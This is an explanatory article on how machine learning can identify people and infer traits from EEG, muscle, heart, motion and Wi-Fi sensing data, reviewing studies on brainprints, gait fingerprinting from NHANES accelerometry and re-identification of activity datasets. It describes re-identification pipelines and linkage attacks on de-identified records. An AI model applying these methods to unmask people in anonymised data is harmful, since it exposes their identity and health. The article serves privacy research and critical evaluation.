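# Inferring identity and sensitive traits from neural and wearable data with machine learning

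## The signals, and what a model can be asked about them

Devices that people wear or keep at home record signals such as the electrical activity of the brain and muscles, the pulse, the movement of an arm and the way a person disturbs the radio waves in a room. A machine-learning model trained on enough of these recordings can estimate things that nobody set out to record, such as who the person is, how old they are, whether they have a heart condition and whether they are under stress. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to recognise people by their heartbeat back to 2001. Legal protection came much later, and as of December 2026 six US states protect "neural data" by statute, each with its own definition, but no federal law does.

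A person might go to bed in a flat with Wi-Fi, wearing a sleep headband and a watch. The headband might be the Muse S Athena, which Muse was selling for about $475 in October 2026. It records brain activity, heart rate, movement and blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and its app sorts the night into light, deep and REM sleep. The watch records pulse and wrist movement. If the router's motion sensing is switched on, it also detects someone getting up at 3 a.m., even if that person is wearing no device.

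### What the sensors record

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage on the scalp. When many thousands of neurons near the surface of the brain are active in step, their small currents add up to a voltage that an electrode can detect through the skull, usually some tens of microvolts. Tec de Monterrey's *Muse 2 Headband Specifications* lists four electrodes for an earlier Muse model, each sampled 256 times a second. That rate captures oscillations up to 128 cycles a second, which is more than enough for sleep, where the rhythms of interest are mostly below 30. The newer Athena has four EEG channels on the head and four auxiliary ones. According to Muse, it also shines near-infrared light into the forehead and samples the result 64 times a second to estimate blood oxygen, a method called functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). A hospital EEG typically uses around twenty electrodes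 or more. A consumer headband has only four, and blinks and jaw muscles produce larger voltages than the brain does, so its recording is sparse and noisy.

Surface electromyography (surface EMG) measures the voltage that muscle fibres produce when a nerve makes them contract. The signal is stronger than EEG and has useful content at much higher frequencies, up to several hundred cycles a second, so good recorders also sample it faster. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a research wristband built at Meta that records 16 channels at 2,000 samples a second. The Myo armband of 2014, now discontinued, recorded eight channels at 200 samples a second, according to *Big data in myoelectric control*. The Meta Neural Band, on sale in 2026, controls the company's Ray-Ban Display glasses. It processes muscle signals together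 with the wrist's acceleration, rotation and orientation. According to Meta's *EMG accessories* page, the decoding happens on the device.

Meta (2025) correctly stresses that a wrist sensor "does not sense neural signals from the brain". But the nervous system controls the muscles, and Kaifosh and Reardon themselves call the muscle signal "a window into the motor commands issued by the central nervous system". Whether a wristband produces neural data in the legal sense depends on the statute.

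Accelerometers are the most common sensor, found in nearly every phone and smartwatch. Muse headbands also have them, and the software library muse-rs lists about 52 samples a second for the older models. According to Apple's *What's new in Core Motion*, ordinary apps can get up to 100 motion samples a second, and during a workout an app on the Apple Watch Series 8 or Ultra can get 800 a second from the accelerometer. A hundred samples a second is ample for walking, since people take about two steps a second. Some headphones, including AirPods Pro, also stream head movement to apps.

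Watches measure heart activity in two ways. The optical method, photoplethysmography, relies on blood absorbing green light. According to Apple, its watch flashes green LEDs into the wrist hundreds of times a second and measures how much light its photodiodes detect; each heartbeat brings more blood, which absorbs more light. An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's electrical impulses. To take one on an Apple Watch, the wearer has to touch the crown with a finger, which closes a circuit between the heart and both arms. The Series 4 and later have the electrodes, except the SE, as do all Ultra models. An ECG usually takes several hundred samples a second, because its sharpest spike lasts only about a tenth of a second. The optical waveform can be sampled far less often. For privacy, the bigger difference is probably that the optical sensor takes readings automatically through the day,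 while the wearer has to choose to take an ECG.

Radio sensing requires no device on the body. A Wi-Fi transmitter sends a known pattern *x* on dozens or hundreds of neighbouring frequencies, and the receiver records what arrives, *y*. For each frequency, the ratio *y*/*x* gives how much the path weakened the signal and how far it shifted the wave. Together, these ratios are called the channel state information. Walls, furniture and bodies all reflect part of the signal, so the ratios change when a body moves. At 5 GHz the wave is about 6 centimetres long, and a chest that rises by half a centimetre changes the length of a reflected path by up to a centimetre, or a sixth of a wave, which is enough to measure. Research set-ups commonly send 100 to 1,000 packets a second, and each packet gives one reading.

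This sensor reached homes on a large scale in 2026. The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* reports that Comcast, an American internet provider, launched a motion-sensing feature called WiFi Motion in 2025 and began rolling out a wider service, Xfinity Shield, on 18 August 2026. Xfinity Shield includes the feature free of charge and covers tens of millions of home routers. Comcast says WiFi Motion is opt-in, detects changes in the radio signal between the router and a connected device, and cannot identify anyone. In an early-access version, customers picked up to three stationary devices, and Comcast warned that the setting for ignoring pets might also miss children of around 40 pounds or less. Other firms, including Plume and Philips Hue, have sensing products, and the IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, published a sensing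 standard in September 2025.

### Four tasks

The same recording can serve four purposes. Identification means finding which of many enrolled people a recording came from. Verification means deciding whether two recordings came from the same person, as when a device checks that its owner is wearing it. Attribute inference estimates something lasting, such as age, sex or a disease. State inference estimates something temporary, such as an emotion, stress, sleepiness or an intended movement.

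Commercial products already make some of these inferences openly. Sleep staging is state inference, and so is turning a pinch of the fingers into a click. Muse's "Brain Age" feature, announced for 19 October 2026, is attribute inference, as its name suggests. Carleton University's *MUSE (Interaxon) project story* (2026) describes a collaboration to find out whether the Athena's sensors can help detect sleep apnea at home, a health inference that many wearers might welcome.

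Privacy is hard to protect because different tasks can use the same recording, so a person who agrees to one task also supplies the data for the others. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* that EEG recorded while someone imagines moving a hand may also carry information about identity, fatigue, attention, disease or emotion.

### From a stretch of signal to an answer

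The software first cuts the recording into windows. A ten-second window from a four-channel headband that samples each channel 256 times a second contains 10,240 numbers. The software then filters out mains hum and slow drift, and may discard windows spoiled by a blink.

The next step reduces the window to a smaller set of numbers. The older way is to compute features that an expert has chosen, for example the strength of the signal in each frequency band or the average time between heartbeats. The newer way is to have a neural network learn its own summary, called an embedding, which is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. To train a network to recognise people, researchers show it many windows and adjust it until windows from the same person give similar embeddings and windows from different people give dissimilar ones. Many systems mix the two approaches. Kaifosh and Reardon fed frequency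 features to the networks that decode handwriting and wrist movement, but let the network for pinches and swipes learn its own filters.

The last step depends on the task. For identification, the software compares the new embedding with the stored embedding of each enrolled person and picks the closest. For verification, it compares only two embeddings and checks whether their similarity passes a threshold. For attributes and states, another small model, trained on examples with known answers, maps the embedding to an output such as "asleep" or "55 years old".

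A foundation model is a network trained in advance on a large body of recordings, often without labels, so that its embeddings suit many tasks. Someone who holds these embeddings can later use them for a new task with relatively few labelled examples. Deleting the raw signal but keeping the embeddings therefore doesn't necessarily remove the sensitive information. Sun and colleagues note that features computed for emotion recognition may keep enough of a person's patterns to re-identify them.

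### How to read the scores

Identification studies usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of recordings for which the model's first choice is the right person. This means little without the chance level. Guessing among 20 people succeeds 5% of the time, so 60% is impressive, but on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, 60% is only slightly better than guessing. If 90% of recordings come from healthy people, a model can score 90% by always answering "healthy".

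Verification needs other measures, because the model can fail in two directions. Suppose it scores ten pairs of recordings for similarity, from 0 to 1. Five are same-person pairs, and they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Five are pairs of different people, and they score 0.65, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the answer is "same person":

| Threshold | Same-person pairs wrongly rejected | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted |
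|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.68 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.55, both error rates are 20%. This shared value is called the equal error rate; lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Here the same-person pair scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

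Medical studies make the same calculations under different names. Suppose the ten scores belong to five ill people and five healthy ones. At the 0.55 threshold, the model catches four of the five ill people, a sensitivity of 80%, and correctly clears four of the five healthy ones, a specificity of 80%. Even at these rates, most of the people it flags will be healthy if the illness is rare. Among 10,000 wearers of whom 1% are ill, it would flag 80 ill people and 1,980 healthy ones, so about 4% of the people flagged would have the illness.

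### Why the test matters as much as the score

If researchers take one recording from each person, train a model on some windows and test it on the others, the model may score well by recognising how the electrodes were placed or an electrical hum in the room, rather than the person. A cross-session test, which uses recordings from a different occasion, removes much of this advantage.

Kaifosh and Reardon measured how much the signals vary between sessions and between people. They took 100 participants who had each recorded at least five sessions of hand gestures, held back one session for testing, and trained a separate model for each person on two, three or four of the rest. Each model missed fewer of its own participant's gestures when it had trained on more sessions. It did much worse on other people, and extra training data barely helped. For 98% of participants, their own model performed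 better than all of the other 99. The differences between people that make gestures harder to decode are what an identifier needs, though the experiment did not try to identify anyone.

Studies may define a session differently. In this one it was a single fitting of the band, and participants could take it off, shift it slightly and put it back on within the same day. Recognizing someone across such sessions is a milder test than recognizing them after a gap of months. For ECG recognition, Hallaj and colleagues report accuracies from 75% to 100%, depending on the device, the length of the recording and the time between recordings.

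Attribute and state inference need a subject-disjoint test, in which none of the people tested contributed training data. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising individuals. For example, if windows from one woman with epilepsy appear in both the training and test sets, a model can get her diagnosis right from her individual pattern without having learnt any general sign of epilepsy. Models can still do well on subject-disjoint tests. Kaifosh and Reardon's general models, trained on hundreds or thousands of people depending on the task, classified gestures and handwriting with more than 90% accuracy for people not in the training data, and personalising the handwriting model improved it by a further 16%.

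Identification also becomes harder when the person sought may not be on the list. In a closed-set test, the right answer is always among the candidates, so the model only has to pick the closest. In an open-set test, it must also be able to return "none of these", so it again needs a threshold and can make both kinds of error. False matches increase with the length of the list. If each comparison with a stranger has a 1% chance of a false match, searching a list of 20 people will produce an average of one false match for every five strangers, and searching a list of 1,000 will produce about ten for every stranger. Real searches are mostly open-set, so a closed-set figure from a few dozen volunteers tends to overstate how well the method would work in practice.

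### Who might draw the inference

The device maker usually knows the customer's name and address already, so it has little use for identification. It has more to gain from inferring attributes and states, and it has the data to train models to do so. Muse, for example, says it has collected a billion minutes of data. A maker can also share information with others. Comcast's terms allow it to disclose information from WiFi Motion without further notice in a law-enforcement investigation, in a dispute to which it is a party, or under a court order or subpoena. Processing on the device, as Meta describes for its wristband, reduces the data the company has to hold.

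When a person gives an app access to motion data so it can count steps, the app gets the accelerometer stream. Tec de Monterrey describes an app, Mind Monitor, that exports the raw voltages from a Muse 2. An employer who issues watches or headbands to staff knows who wears each one, and may have an interest in their fatigue or stress that the staff don't share.

A buyer of data or a researcher with a public dataset starts with recordings but no names. Anyone can download some public datasets with one click. Hallaj and colleagues think the chance of identifying someone from such recordings alone is low but not negligible, and they worry that data brokers and others could combine the recordings with outside information. For these parties, identification is the step that matters, because an inferred illness can do little harm to a particular person until someone knows who has it.

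## Recognising a person from brain recordings

A person can be recognised in unnamed EEG recordings only if EEG differs enough between people and each person's EEG stays recognisable from one occasion to the next. There is good evidence that EEG differs between people. How recognisable a person's EEG stays depends on the time between recordings, the equipment and how much of that person's EEG the searcher already has.

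### Why EEG differs between people and drifts within one

The thicker a person's skull, the weaker the voltage that reaches the electrodes. Everyone's cortex also folds differently, and the direction of a fold determines which electrodes its currents reach most strongly, so two people would produce different recordings even if their neurons did exactly the same thing. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) also attributes differences between people's recordings to their baseline rhythms and the mental strategies they use for a task.

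The best-known rhythm is alpha, an oscillation of 8 to 13 cycles a second that is strongest at the back of the head when someone relaxes with closed eyes. Each adult has a typical alpha frequency, perhaps 9 cycles a second for one person and 11 for another, and it changes little from week to week. The rhythms sit on a background, called the 1/f background, whose power falls steadily as frequency rises and whose shape also varies between people. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that differences between people dominated the embeddings of EEG foundation models, outweighing the conditions the models were supposed to detect. In two of the models, LaBraM and CBraMod, the 1/f background carried some of the identifying information and was stable across sessions. Researchers call a pattern that is distinctive to one person a "brainprint".

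A person's EEG signal also changes from day to day. The cap may sit a few millimetres further forward, and the contact between electrode and skin varies. *Evidence of Task-Independent Person-Specific Signatures in EEG using Subspace Techniques* (2020) lists both effects, along with interference from the power supply. Sleepiness weakens alpha waves and increases slower ones. Stress, medication and a haircut can all affect the signal, and alpha waves slow in old age. Amplifiers and electrode layouts differ between manufacturers.

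### From raw signal to ranked candidates

*Biometric identification and authentication based on EEG signals* (García Bautista, 2026), a master's thesis written with the Spanish EEG company Bitbrain, describes an identification system that uses recordings from 49 people with depression. Each person attended about eight sessions and wore 16 electrodes.

For each window of the signal and each electrode, the software calculates the power at each frequency from 1 to 45 cycles a second. With one value per frequency, 16 electrodes would give 720 numbers per window. It then takes logarithms so that the much stronger slow waves don't swamp the fast ones. A classifier trained on the person's other sessions gives the window a score for each of the 49 enrolled people. Sorting the scores ranks the candidates, with the model's answer at the top. Finally, the software combines the results from all the windows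 of a recording by voting.

Voting across a recording's windows substantially reduced errors. On sessions held back from training, identification was correct for 94.05% of single windows and 99.06% of whole recordings, compared with about 2% by chance. In an open-set test with recordings from 24 people who had never enrolled, the equal error rate was 14.56% for single windows and 4.00% for whole recordings.

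A classifier like this needs retraining whenever someone new enrols. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, avoided this by training a network on 230 people to turn one second of EEG into an embedding. They tested it on 100 other people, using a simple distance to compare each new sample with the person's first session. Sorting the stored people by their distance from a new sample gives a ranked list. This requires stored embeddings to compare with, and *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) points out that a service creates this reference set when it keeps the embeddings of its enrolled users.

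### The early experiments

The first studies were small. *Leveraging Multiple Distinct EEG Training Sessions for Improvement of Spectral-Based Biometric Verification* (Plucińska, Jędrzejewski and colleagues, 2023) describes one that recorded four people in 45 sessions each and 75 others in one session each. That study used a single pair of electrodes, split the alpha band into overlapping slices, and verified the four people with 80% to 100% accuracy. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) describes a 2001 study of 40 people that reached 49% to 85% accuracy.

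In 2007 Sébastien Marcel and José del R. Millán studied verification rather than identification. They borrowed a method from speaker recognition, which builds a general statistical model from many people, adapts it to one user, and tests whether a new recording fits the adapted model better than the general one. Their data came from nine people recorded over three days. In 2010 another group used data from ten people in five sessions over two weeks, and reached a recognition rate of 81% with four electrodes and 71% with two.

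Later studies ran longer but were not much larger. Fallahi and colleagues summarise a 2016 study of 50 people in which the equal error rate was around 10% after a week and about 15% after an average of 34 days. Another study, from 2018, followed 45 people through six sessions over three years and reported rates between 6.6% and 10.7%. Before the work of Fallahi and colleagues, no multi-session study had included more than 55 people.

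People can also be identified from functional MRI, which measures blood flow throughout the brain. Researchers use these measurements to calculate how strongly the signals from each pair of brain regions rise and fall together, a pattern called the functional connectome. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues scanned 126 people on two days and showed that this pattern could pick a person out of the group, a method now called "connectome fingerprinting". *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) repeated the idea with 955 people. It cut each person's data into segments and found that, for 87% of segments, the most similar other segment came from the same person. This is an easy test because the matching segments could come from the same recording. The embeddings of three brain foundation models did not distinguish people at all, so pretraining on brain data does not always preserve identity.

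### What recent EEG studies found

Derakhshesh, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *Cueless EEG Imagined Speech for Subject Identification*, asked 11 people to imagine saying a word they had picked from a list of five. Each person did five sessions. The researchers trained on the first three, tuned on the fourth and tested on the fifth, and their best network identified the right person in 99.44% of trials (the text also gives 98.87%, with a standard deviation of 0.41). But all five sessions took place on one day, within about five hours and apparently without refitting the cap. Even in that period, when the researchers trained on one session at a time, accuracy fell as the time between the training and test sessions grew.

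Gharleghi, Fuhrmeister and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Brain Activity Says about You*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT, tried the harder problem of verification across sessions and datasets, which means judging whether two recordings came from the same person. They used two datasets with different electrode layouts, one of them made up of patients. Their model turned each recording into an embedding and verified identity with an accuracy above 80%. The result is good evidence that something personal in the recordings carries over to new equipment and new people. Fraunhofer's press release, *EEG without "Brainprint"*, describes this as recognising personal patterns in other datasets, but the method could not name anyone by itself, and with error rates of that order a search through a long list of strangers would return many false matches.

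In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) tested the attack that matters most for published data, which is linking two sessions released separately. They used a public dataset of 54 people who had each imagined hand movements in two sessions. Their attacker trained on the labelled first session, then had to identify who produced each trial in the second. It used covariance, a measure of how each pair of electrodes varies together, between 8 and 30 Hz. Without the researchers' defence, it identified 90.8% of single trials correctly, against 1.85% by chance. Pooling all the trials in a session gave 90.7%, or 49 of the 54 people. Pooling removes random noise, but it can't help if a person's whole session has shifted towards someone else's.

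Fallahi and colleagues used the largest set of repeated recordings, with 6,007 sessions from 345 people, an average of 17 each, collected in a memory experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. With one second of EEG and one enrolment session, the equal error rate was 10.28%. The rate was 6.7% when sessions were a day apart, 7.6% at a week, and 14.3% after a year. It reached 47.5% in the fifth year, which is close to guessing, but that figure is unreliable because few people came back that late.

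The studies are easier to judge side by side:

| Study | People | Gap between training and test recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derakhshesh and colleagues | 11 | Hours, same day | 99.44% identification |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 | Another day | 44.82% identification, 98.70% after recalibration |
| Plucińska and colleagues | 29 | Days to weeks (20 sessions over about 70 days) | 96.7% verification accuracy |
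| Fuhrmeister and colleagues | 35 | Two nights, probably mixed | 86% identification |
| García Bautista | 49 | Separate sessions | 99.06% identification, per recording |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan | 54 | Another day | 90.8% identification, per trial |
| Fallahi and colleagues | 345 (100 tested) | One day to over five years | 10.28% equal error rate from one second |
| García Bautista | 3,059 | None, same session | 95.8% identification |

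The near-perfect scores come from studies with few people, from same-day data, or from models that had already seen many sessions of each person. The study in the last row is impressive for its size. Its model trained on recordings of children and adolescents doing some tasks, then recognised the same people doing others. But each child came only once, so the cap stayed in place between tasks. Fallahi and colleagues set the strictest test, with new people, one enrolment session and long gaps, and their error rates are the highest of the verification results. *Impact of EEG Frequency Bands and Data Separation on the Performance* also criticises the older literature because most of it used a single session, a single day or a handful of people.

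### When the day, the task or the headset changes

*Adversarial Deep Learning in EEG Biometrics* (2019) measured how recording on a new day affects identification. A network told ten people apart with about 99% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same session, but with at most 72% on a new one. To test how much the network relied on the session, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict, from the first network's features, which session a half-second of EEG came from. They then penalised the first network whenever the prediction was correct. A moderate penalty raised accuracy on a new session by up to 6%, but a strong one also removed information about the person, because session and identity information are mixed together in the signal.

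Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification*, found an even bigger drop in accuracy. They recorded 14 people on two days with 64 electrodes. A classifier trained on the first day identified the right person in 44.82% of the second day's trials, compared with 7.14% by chance. When they added labelled trials from the second day, at most a fifth of them or about a minute of signal per person, accuracy rose to 98.70%.

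This jump may occur because the extra minute teaches the model how a person's brain signal varies, or because the added trials and the test trials share effects of how the cap was fitted that day. Chen and colleagues kept the two sets of trials separate, but they acknowledge that neighbouring trials could be split between them, so both explanations are probably partly right. An outsider with one old recording and no labels from the new day would not have the extra minute, but could still exceed the lower figure, since Muhaimin and Nagarajan got about 90% from 54 people without any second-day labels. The choice of features seems to matter as much as a day's gap between recordings.

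Training on more sessions helps a model distinguish a person's traits from the effects of the recording day. Plucińska and colleagues recorded EEG from 29 people in 20 sessions each, sitting at rest with open eyes, and always tested on the last five sessions. Training on 15 sessions gave 96.7% accuracy, but using more than eight made no significant difference. They warn that a model trained on a single recording may, in extreme cases, learn the interference in it instead of the EEG.

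Home recordings carry a similar risk. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, a study mainly about removing identity from EEG, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) identified 35 sleepers from two channels with 86% accuracy, compared with 2.9% for guessing. The sleepers wore the device for two nights at home. The paper describes a stratified split of the data rather than a split by night, so the model was probably trained on parts of the same nights it was tested on. The researchers suspect that noise from the device or the home made some sleepers unusually easy to recognise.

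The task a person does during recording also affects recognition, though less than the day of recording does. Patel, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Biometric verification in Epilepsy*, recorded 30 healthy people and 30 people with epilepsy while they rested, watched relaxing, funny or frightening videos, or looked at flickering characters. They enrolled people in one condition and tested them in another. In both groups, verification got worse as the conditions grew less alike. García Bautista found a similar effect in 47 older adults who wore only two electrodes. After training on short calibration and evaluation tasks, the system still matched 95% of the longer recordings from a different task to the right person, but it was much worse at rejecting people who weren't enrolled, with an equal error rate of 36%. Training on the longer recordings and testing on the short ones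 lowered that rate to 15%.

Changing the headset can reduce recognition accuracy the most. The Pennsylvania recordings came from two versions of one company's laboratory net and a laboratory cap made by another company, BioSemi. A model that Fallahi and colleagues trained only on recordings from the newer net had an equal error rate of 9.24% on that net, 16.06% on the older one and 33.35% on the BioSemi cap. When they plotted the embeddings of a model trained on all three systems, the BioSemi recordings formed a separate group, and the samples within each person's cluster grouped by session.

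They also enrolled people on one headset and verified them on another. The error was about 12.5% between the two nets, but 39% to 44% between the newer net and the BioSemi cap, which is not much better than guessing. The likely reason is that too few people in the training set had worn both the cap and the newer net for the network to learn what stays the same when a person switches between them. Only nine had worn both, in either order, while 122 had worn the older net and then the newer one.

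The same confusion can also raise scores. If each person in a pooled dataset has used only one make of headset, a model can rule out most of the candidates by recognising the make, without using anything about the brain. This could mislead a searcher who pools recordings from several clinics, or a company that wants to show how well its system works.

### How many seconds and electrodes are enough

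When Fallahi and colleagues averaged over more one-second samples, the equal error rate fell from 10.28% with one second to 6.22% with four and 4.59% with 32, so most of the improvement came in the first four seconds. Adding a second enrolment session also reduced the error, from 3.04% to 1.54%, when they verified people at their next visit with four seconds of signal.

These rates are still far from what a secure login requires. With one enrolment session, four seconds of signal and a threshold strict enough to accept only one stranger in a thousand, the system rejected the right person about half the time across all later sessions. Someone searching a database at the same threshold would miss about half of the true matches.

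In favourable conditions, a person can be identified with very few electrodes. García Bautista repeated the 49-person experiment with one electrode at a time. Accuracy was 99% with only Cz, the electrode at the top of the head, and 94% with the worst of the 16. Three well-chosen electrodes did as well as all 16. The best positions are uncertain, though. Electrodes at the back of the head were among the weakest in García Bautista's thesis, while Fallahi and colleagues got their lowest error from the back when they compared regions with 12 electrodes each. García Bautista suggests that central electrodes may have done well partly because they pick up less noise.

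The closest evidence for consumer headsets is a simulation. Fallahi and colleagues kept only the laboratory-cap electrodes that match a commercial device's layout, and trained a new model for each layout. The equal error rate was 10.28% with 93 electrode positions, 13.37% with the 14 of an Emotiv Epoc X and 18.18% with the four of a Muse 2. With four seconds of signal and two enrolment sessions, the error rate for the four-electrode layout fell to 6.39%, about four times that of the full cap under the same conditions. A real headband would probably do worse, since the simulation used laboratory sensors fitted by trained staff, while the Muse's electrodes sit on the forehead, close to the eyes, and behind the ears.

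A headset company could make up some of this difference with more data. In the Pennsylvania recordings, the error fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of people in the training set. Fallahi and colleagues extrapolate that training on between 2,000 and 16,000 people, depending on the device, might bring EEG close to the standards for commercial biometrics. That would be a very large laboratory study, but a headband company may already have recordings from more customers, many of them made night after night on the same device.

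## Recognising a person from movement and heartbeat

Few people own an EEG headband, but many wear a watch that records their movement and pulse all day. Researchers have published such recordings from thousands of people. Movement data can reveal a person's identity through how they walk and when they are active.

Koffman, Crainiceanu and Leroux (2023), in *Walking fingerprinting*, describe gait as a product of stride length, step rate, joint angles, foot shape and centre of mass, which depend on height, weight, body composition and fitness. Most of these change slowly, and people find it hard to imitate someone else's walk or permanently change their own. But a person's gait also varies with shoes, surface, tiredness and mood.

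A person's daily routine can also help identify them, and it shows up in coarser data. A record of how much someone moved in each 20-minute period can show roughly when they get up, commute and go to bed, even though it has no detail about individual steps.

### Turning a week of wrist movement into a fingerprint

Most gait studies have used short walks under controlled conditions. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, tried to recognise people from their walking in daily life. They used data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which samples the US population. Between 2011 and 2014, about 16,000 participants, including children, wore a wrist accelerometer that took 80 readings a second for up to a week. The survey released the raw data in 2022.

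The data didn't include a record of when participants were walking, so the researchers used an algorithm called ADEPT, which searches for stretches of signal that match the pattern of a stride. They kept only bouts of at least ten seconds. ADEPT misses some walking, but this matters little because the method needs only a few minutes of it. ADEPT found a median of 17 minutes of walking per participant over the week. The researchers excluded anyone with less than three minutes, leaving 13,367 people.

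An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and the reading on each axis changes if the strap slips round the wrist. The researchers therefore combined the three readings into one number, *v* = √(x² + y² + z²), which stays the same however the device is turned. They expressed *v* in units of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, so *v* is 1 *g* when the wrist is at rest.

Next they turned each second of walking into three images. For the first, they plotted each reading as a point, with its value on one axis and the value 0.15 seconds earlier on the other. They divided the plot, which runs from 0 to 3 *g* on both axes, into a grid of 12 by 12 cells and counted the points in each. For example, a reading of 1.1 *g* that follows one of 0.8 *g* adds one to the cell for 1 to 1.25 *g* now and 0.75 to 1 *g* earlier. They made the other two images the same way with lags of 0.30 and 0.45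 seconds. Each image has 144 cells, so each second gives 432 counts.

A gentle walker's points stay close to 1 *g*, while hard steps and a swinging arm spread them out. The lags add information about rhythm, because the value 0.15 seconds earlier depends on how fast the person moves through the stride. Because the image has no time axis, the software doesn't need to line up one person's steps with another's. Earlier methods often relied on this alignment, which is error-prone with wrist data.

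Many cells are nearly always empty, and dropping the uninformative ones left about 77 counts. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression for each person, using 135 seconds of that person's walking and the same amount from everybody else. Each model multiplies every count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that a given second of walking belongs to that person. To identify a new piece of walking, the software runs it through all the models and ranks the candidates by their scores.

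To check that the method recognises gait and not some other habit of movement, Koffman and colleagues also trained models on seconds picked at random from the whole week. These models ranked the right person first 0.13% of the time, compared with 34% for the same kind of model trained on walking.

### More people and a different day

The researchers tested the method in two ways, each using three minutes of walking per person. In one test, they mixed seconds of walking from the whole week and held back a quarter of them for testing. In the other, they trained on one day and tested on a later day. The table shows how often the basic model ranked the right person first. Where there were several groups of the same size, the figure is the median.

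| People in the group | Days mixed | Tested on a later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 2.1% |
| Everyone eligible (13,367 or 10,770) | 9.7% | 0.03% |

Accuracy fell as the group grew, partly because a larger group contains more people with a similar walk. It also fell because each person in the full sample supplies less than 0.01% of the training data, so a model can score well by nearly always predicting "someone else". Giving more weight to each person's own seconds of data raised accuracy from 9.7% to 34% when training and test data were mixed across days. In tests on a later day, the best accuracy for the full sample was 5.2%, which the researchers got by shortlisting the top 1% of candidates and training new models on only that shortlist.

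Koffman and colleagues also report that, in the test with mixed days, the correct person was in the top 1% of predictions 96% of the time. With 13,367 people, the top 1% is a list of about 134 names. When tested on a later day, the best model had the correct person in its top 1%, about 108 names, 32% of the time.

A score of 5.2% is around 560 times better than guessing, so some of a person's gait carries over from one day to the next. But the mixed test is easy for the same reason as same-day EEG tests, since a test second could come from the same walk as a training second. The researchers attribute the poor results on later days to real differences in how people walk and to changes in how the device sat on the wrist.

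Their earlier work showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the 2023 study, 32 people each walked about a kilometre outdoors, and every method identified at least 95% of them. With 153 people who walked a 20-metre path six times on each of two occasions, accuracy reached 98% in the easiest task but fell to 54% when the researchers trained on data from one occasion and tested on data from the other, at least a week later.

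More data per person improves accuracy. With 30 minutes of walking per person, accuracy on a later day rose from 28% to 59% among 100 people, and was 27% among 1,541 people. A faster but less precise step detector found 30 minutes of walking for 15,374 people. The weighted model identified 65% of them when days were mixed, but only 3.5% on a later day. A company that stores months of data from each customer might therefore identify people more accurately than the survey suggests, particularly if it trains on many different days, which the researchers did not try.

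The computing required would not stop many people. Finding the walking with ADEPT took the equivalent of 700 days on a single processor core, but the faster detector needed 50. Models trained against 500 other people did as well as models trained against all 13,367, because each model only has to learn how its own person differs from a typical walker. Once the walking has been found, Koffman and colleagues estimate that a standard computer could do the rest for 15,000 people in 21 hours. They were interested in medical uses, since a change in someone's usual gait might be an early sign of illness or a higher risk of falling.

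### The 2018 study of activity and demographics

In January 2018, news reports described how location data from fitness trackers had revealed the sites of military bases, and companies began to restrict what they shared. Later that year, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, examined whether people could still be re-identified from activity data without location. They used NHANES recordings from 2003 to 2006, collected with hip-worn monitors. They added up the activity in each 20-minute period, trained a model on data from Monday to Wednesday and tested it on data from Thursday and Friday.

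The model matched 94.9% of 4,720 adults and 87.4% of 2,427 children in the 2003–2004 survey to the right record number. But it did not have only their movements to go on. It also knew each person's age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. The results for adults in the same survey show how much each kind of information contributed:

| What the model knew | Adults matched correctly |
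|---|---|
| Activity only | 5.9% |
| Age, sex and activity | 32.0% |
| All six demographic facts, no activity | 81% |
| All six demographic facts and activity | 94.9% |

The demographic facts contributed most to identifying people, and activity helped to separate those who shared them. Activity alone had a success rate of 5.9%, compared with about 0.02% for guessing. When the researchers used one total for each day instead of 72, that rate fell to 0.23%, so most of the identifying information lay in when people moved. Na and colleagues suspect that the model was partly matching daily rhythms.

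Na and colleagues considered the threat of an employer that has its staff's names, demographic details and activity data from a wellness programme, then receives from a healthcare provider "de-identified" health records that include activity data. By matching the two datasets, the employer learns whose health records they are. The researchers argue that matching record numbers is mathematically the same as matching names.

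That is true of the algorithm, but the test data were much more favourable than an employer's would be. Both halves came from the same monitor in the same week of one survey, and the demographic answers were identical because they came from a single interview. An employer's recordings would come from another device, perhaps from another month, and its figure for household income might be missing or out of date. The study therefore shows that the records were distinctive, but gives little idea of how often an attack on named people would succeed.

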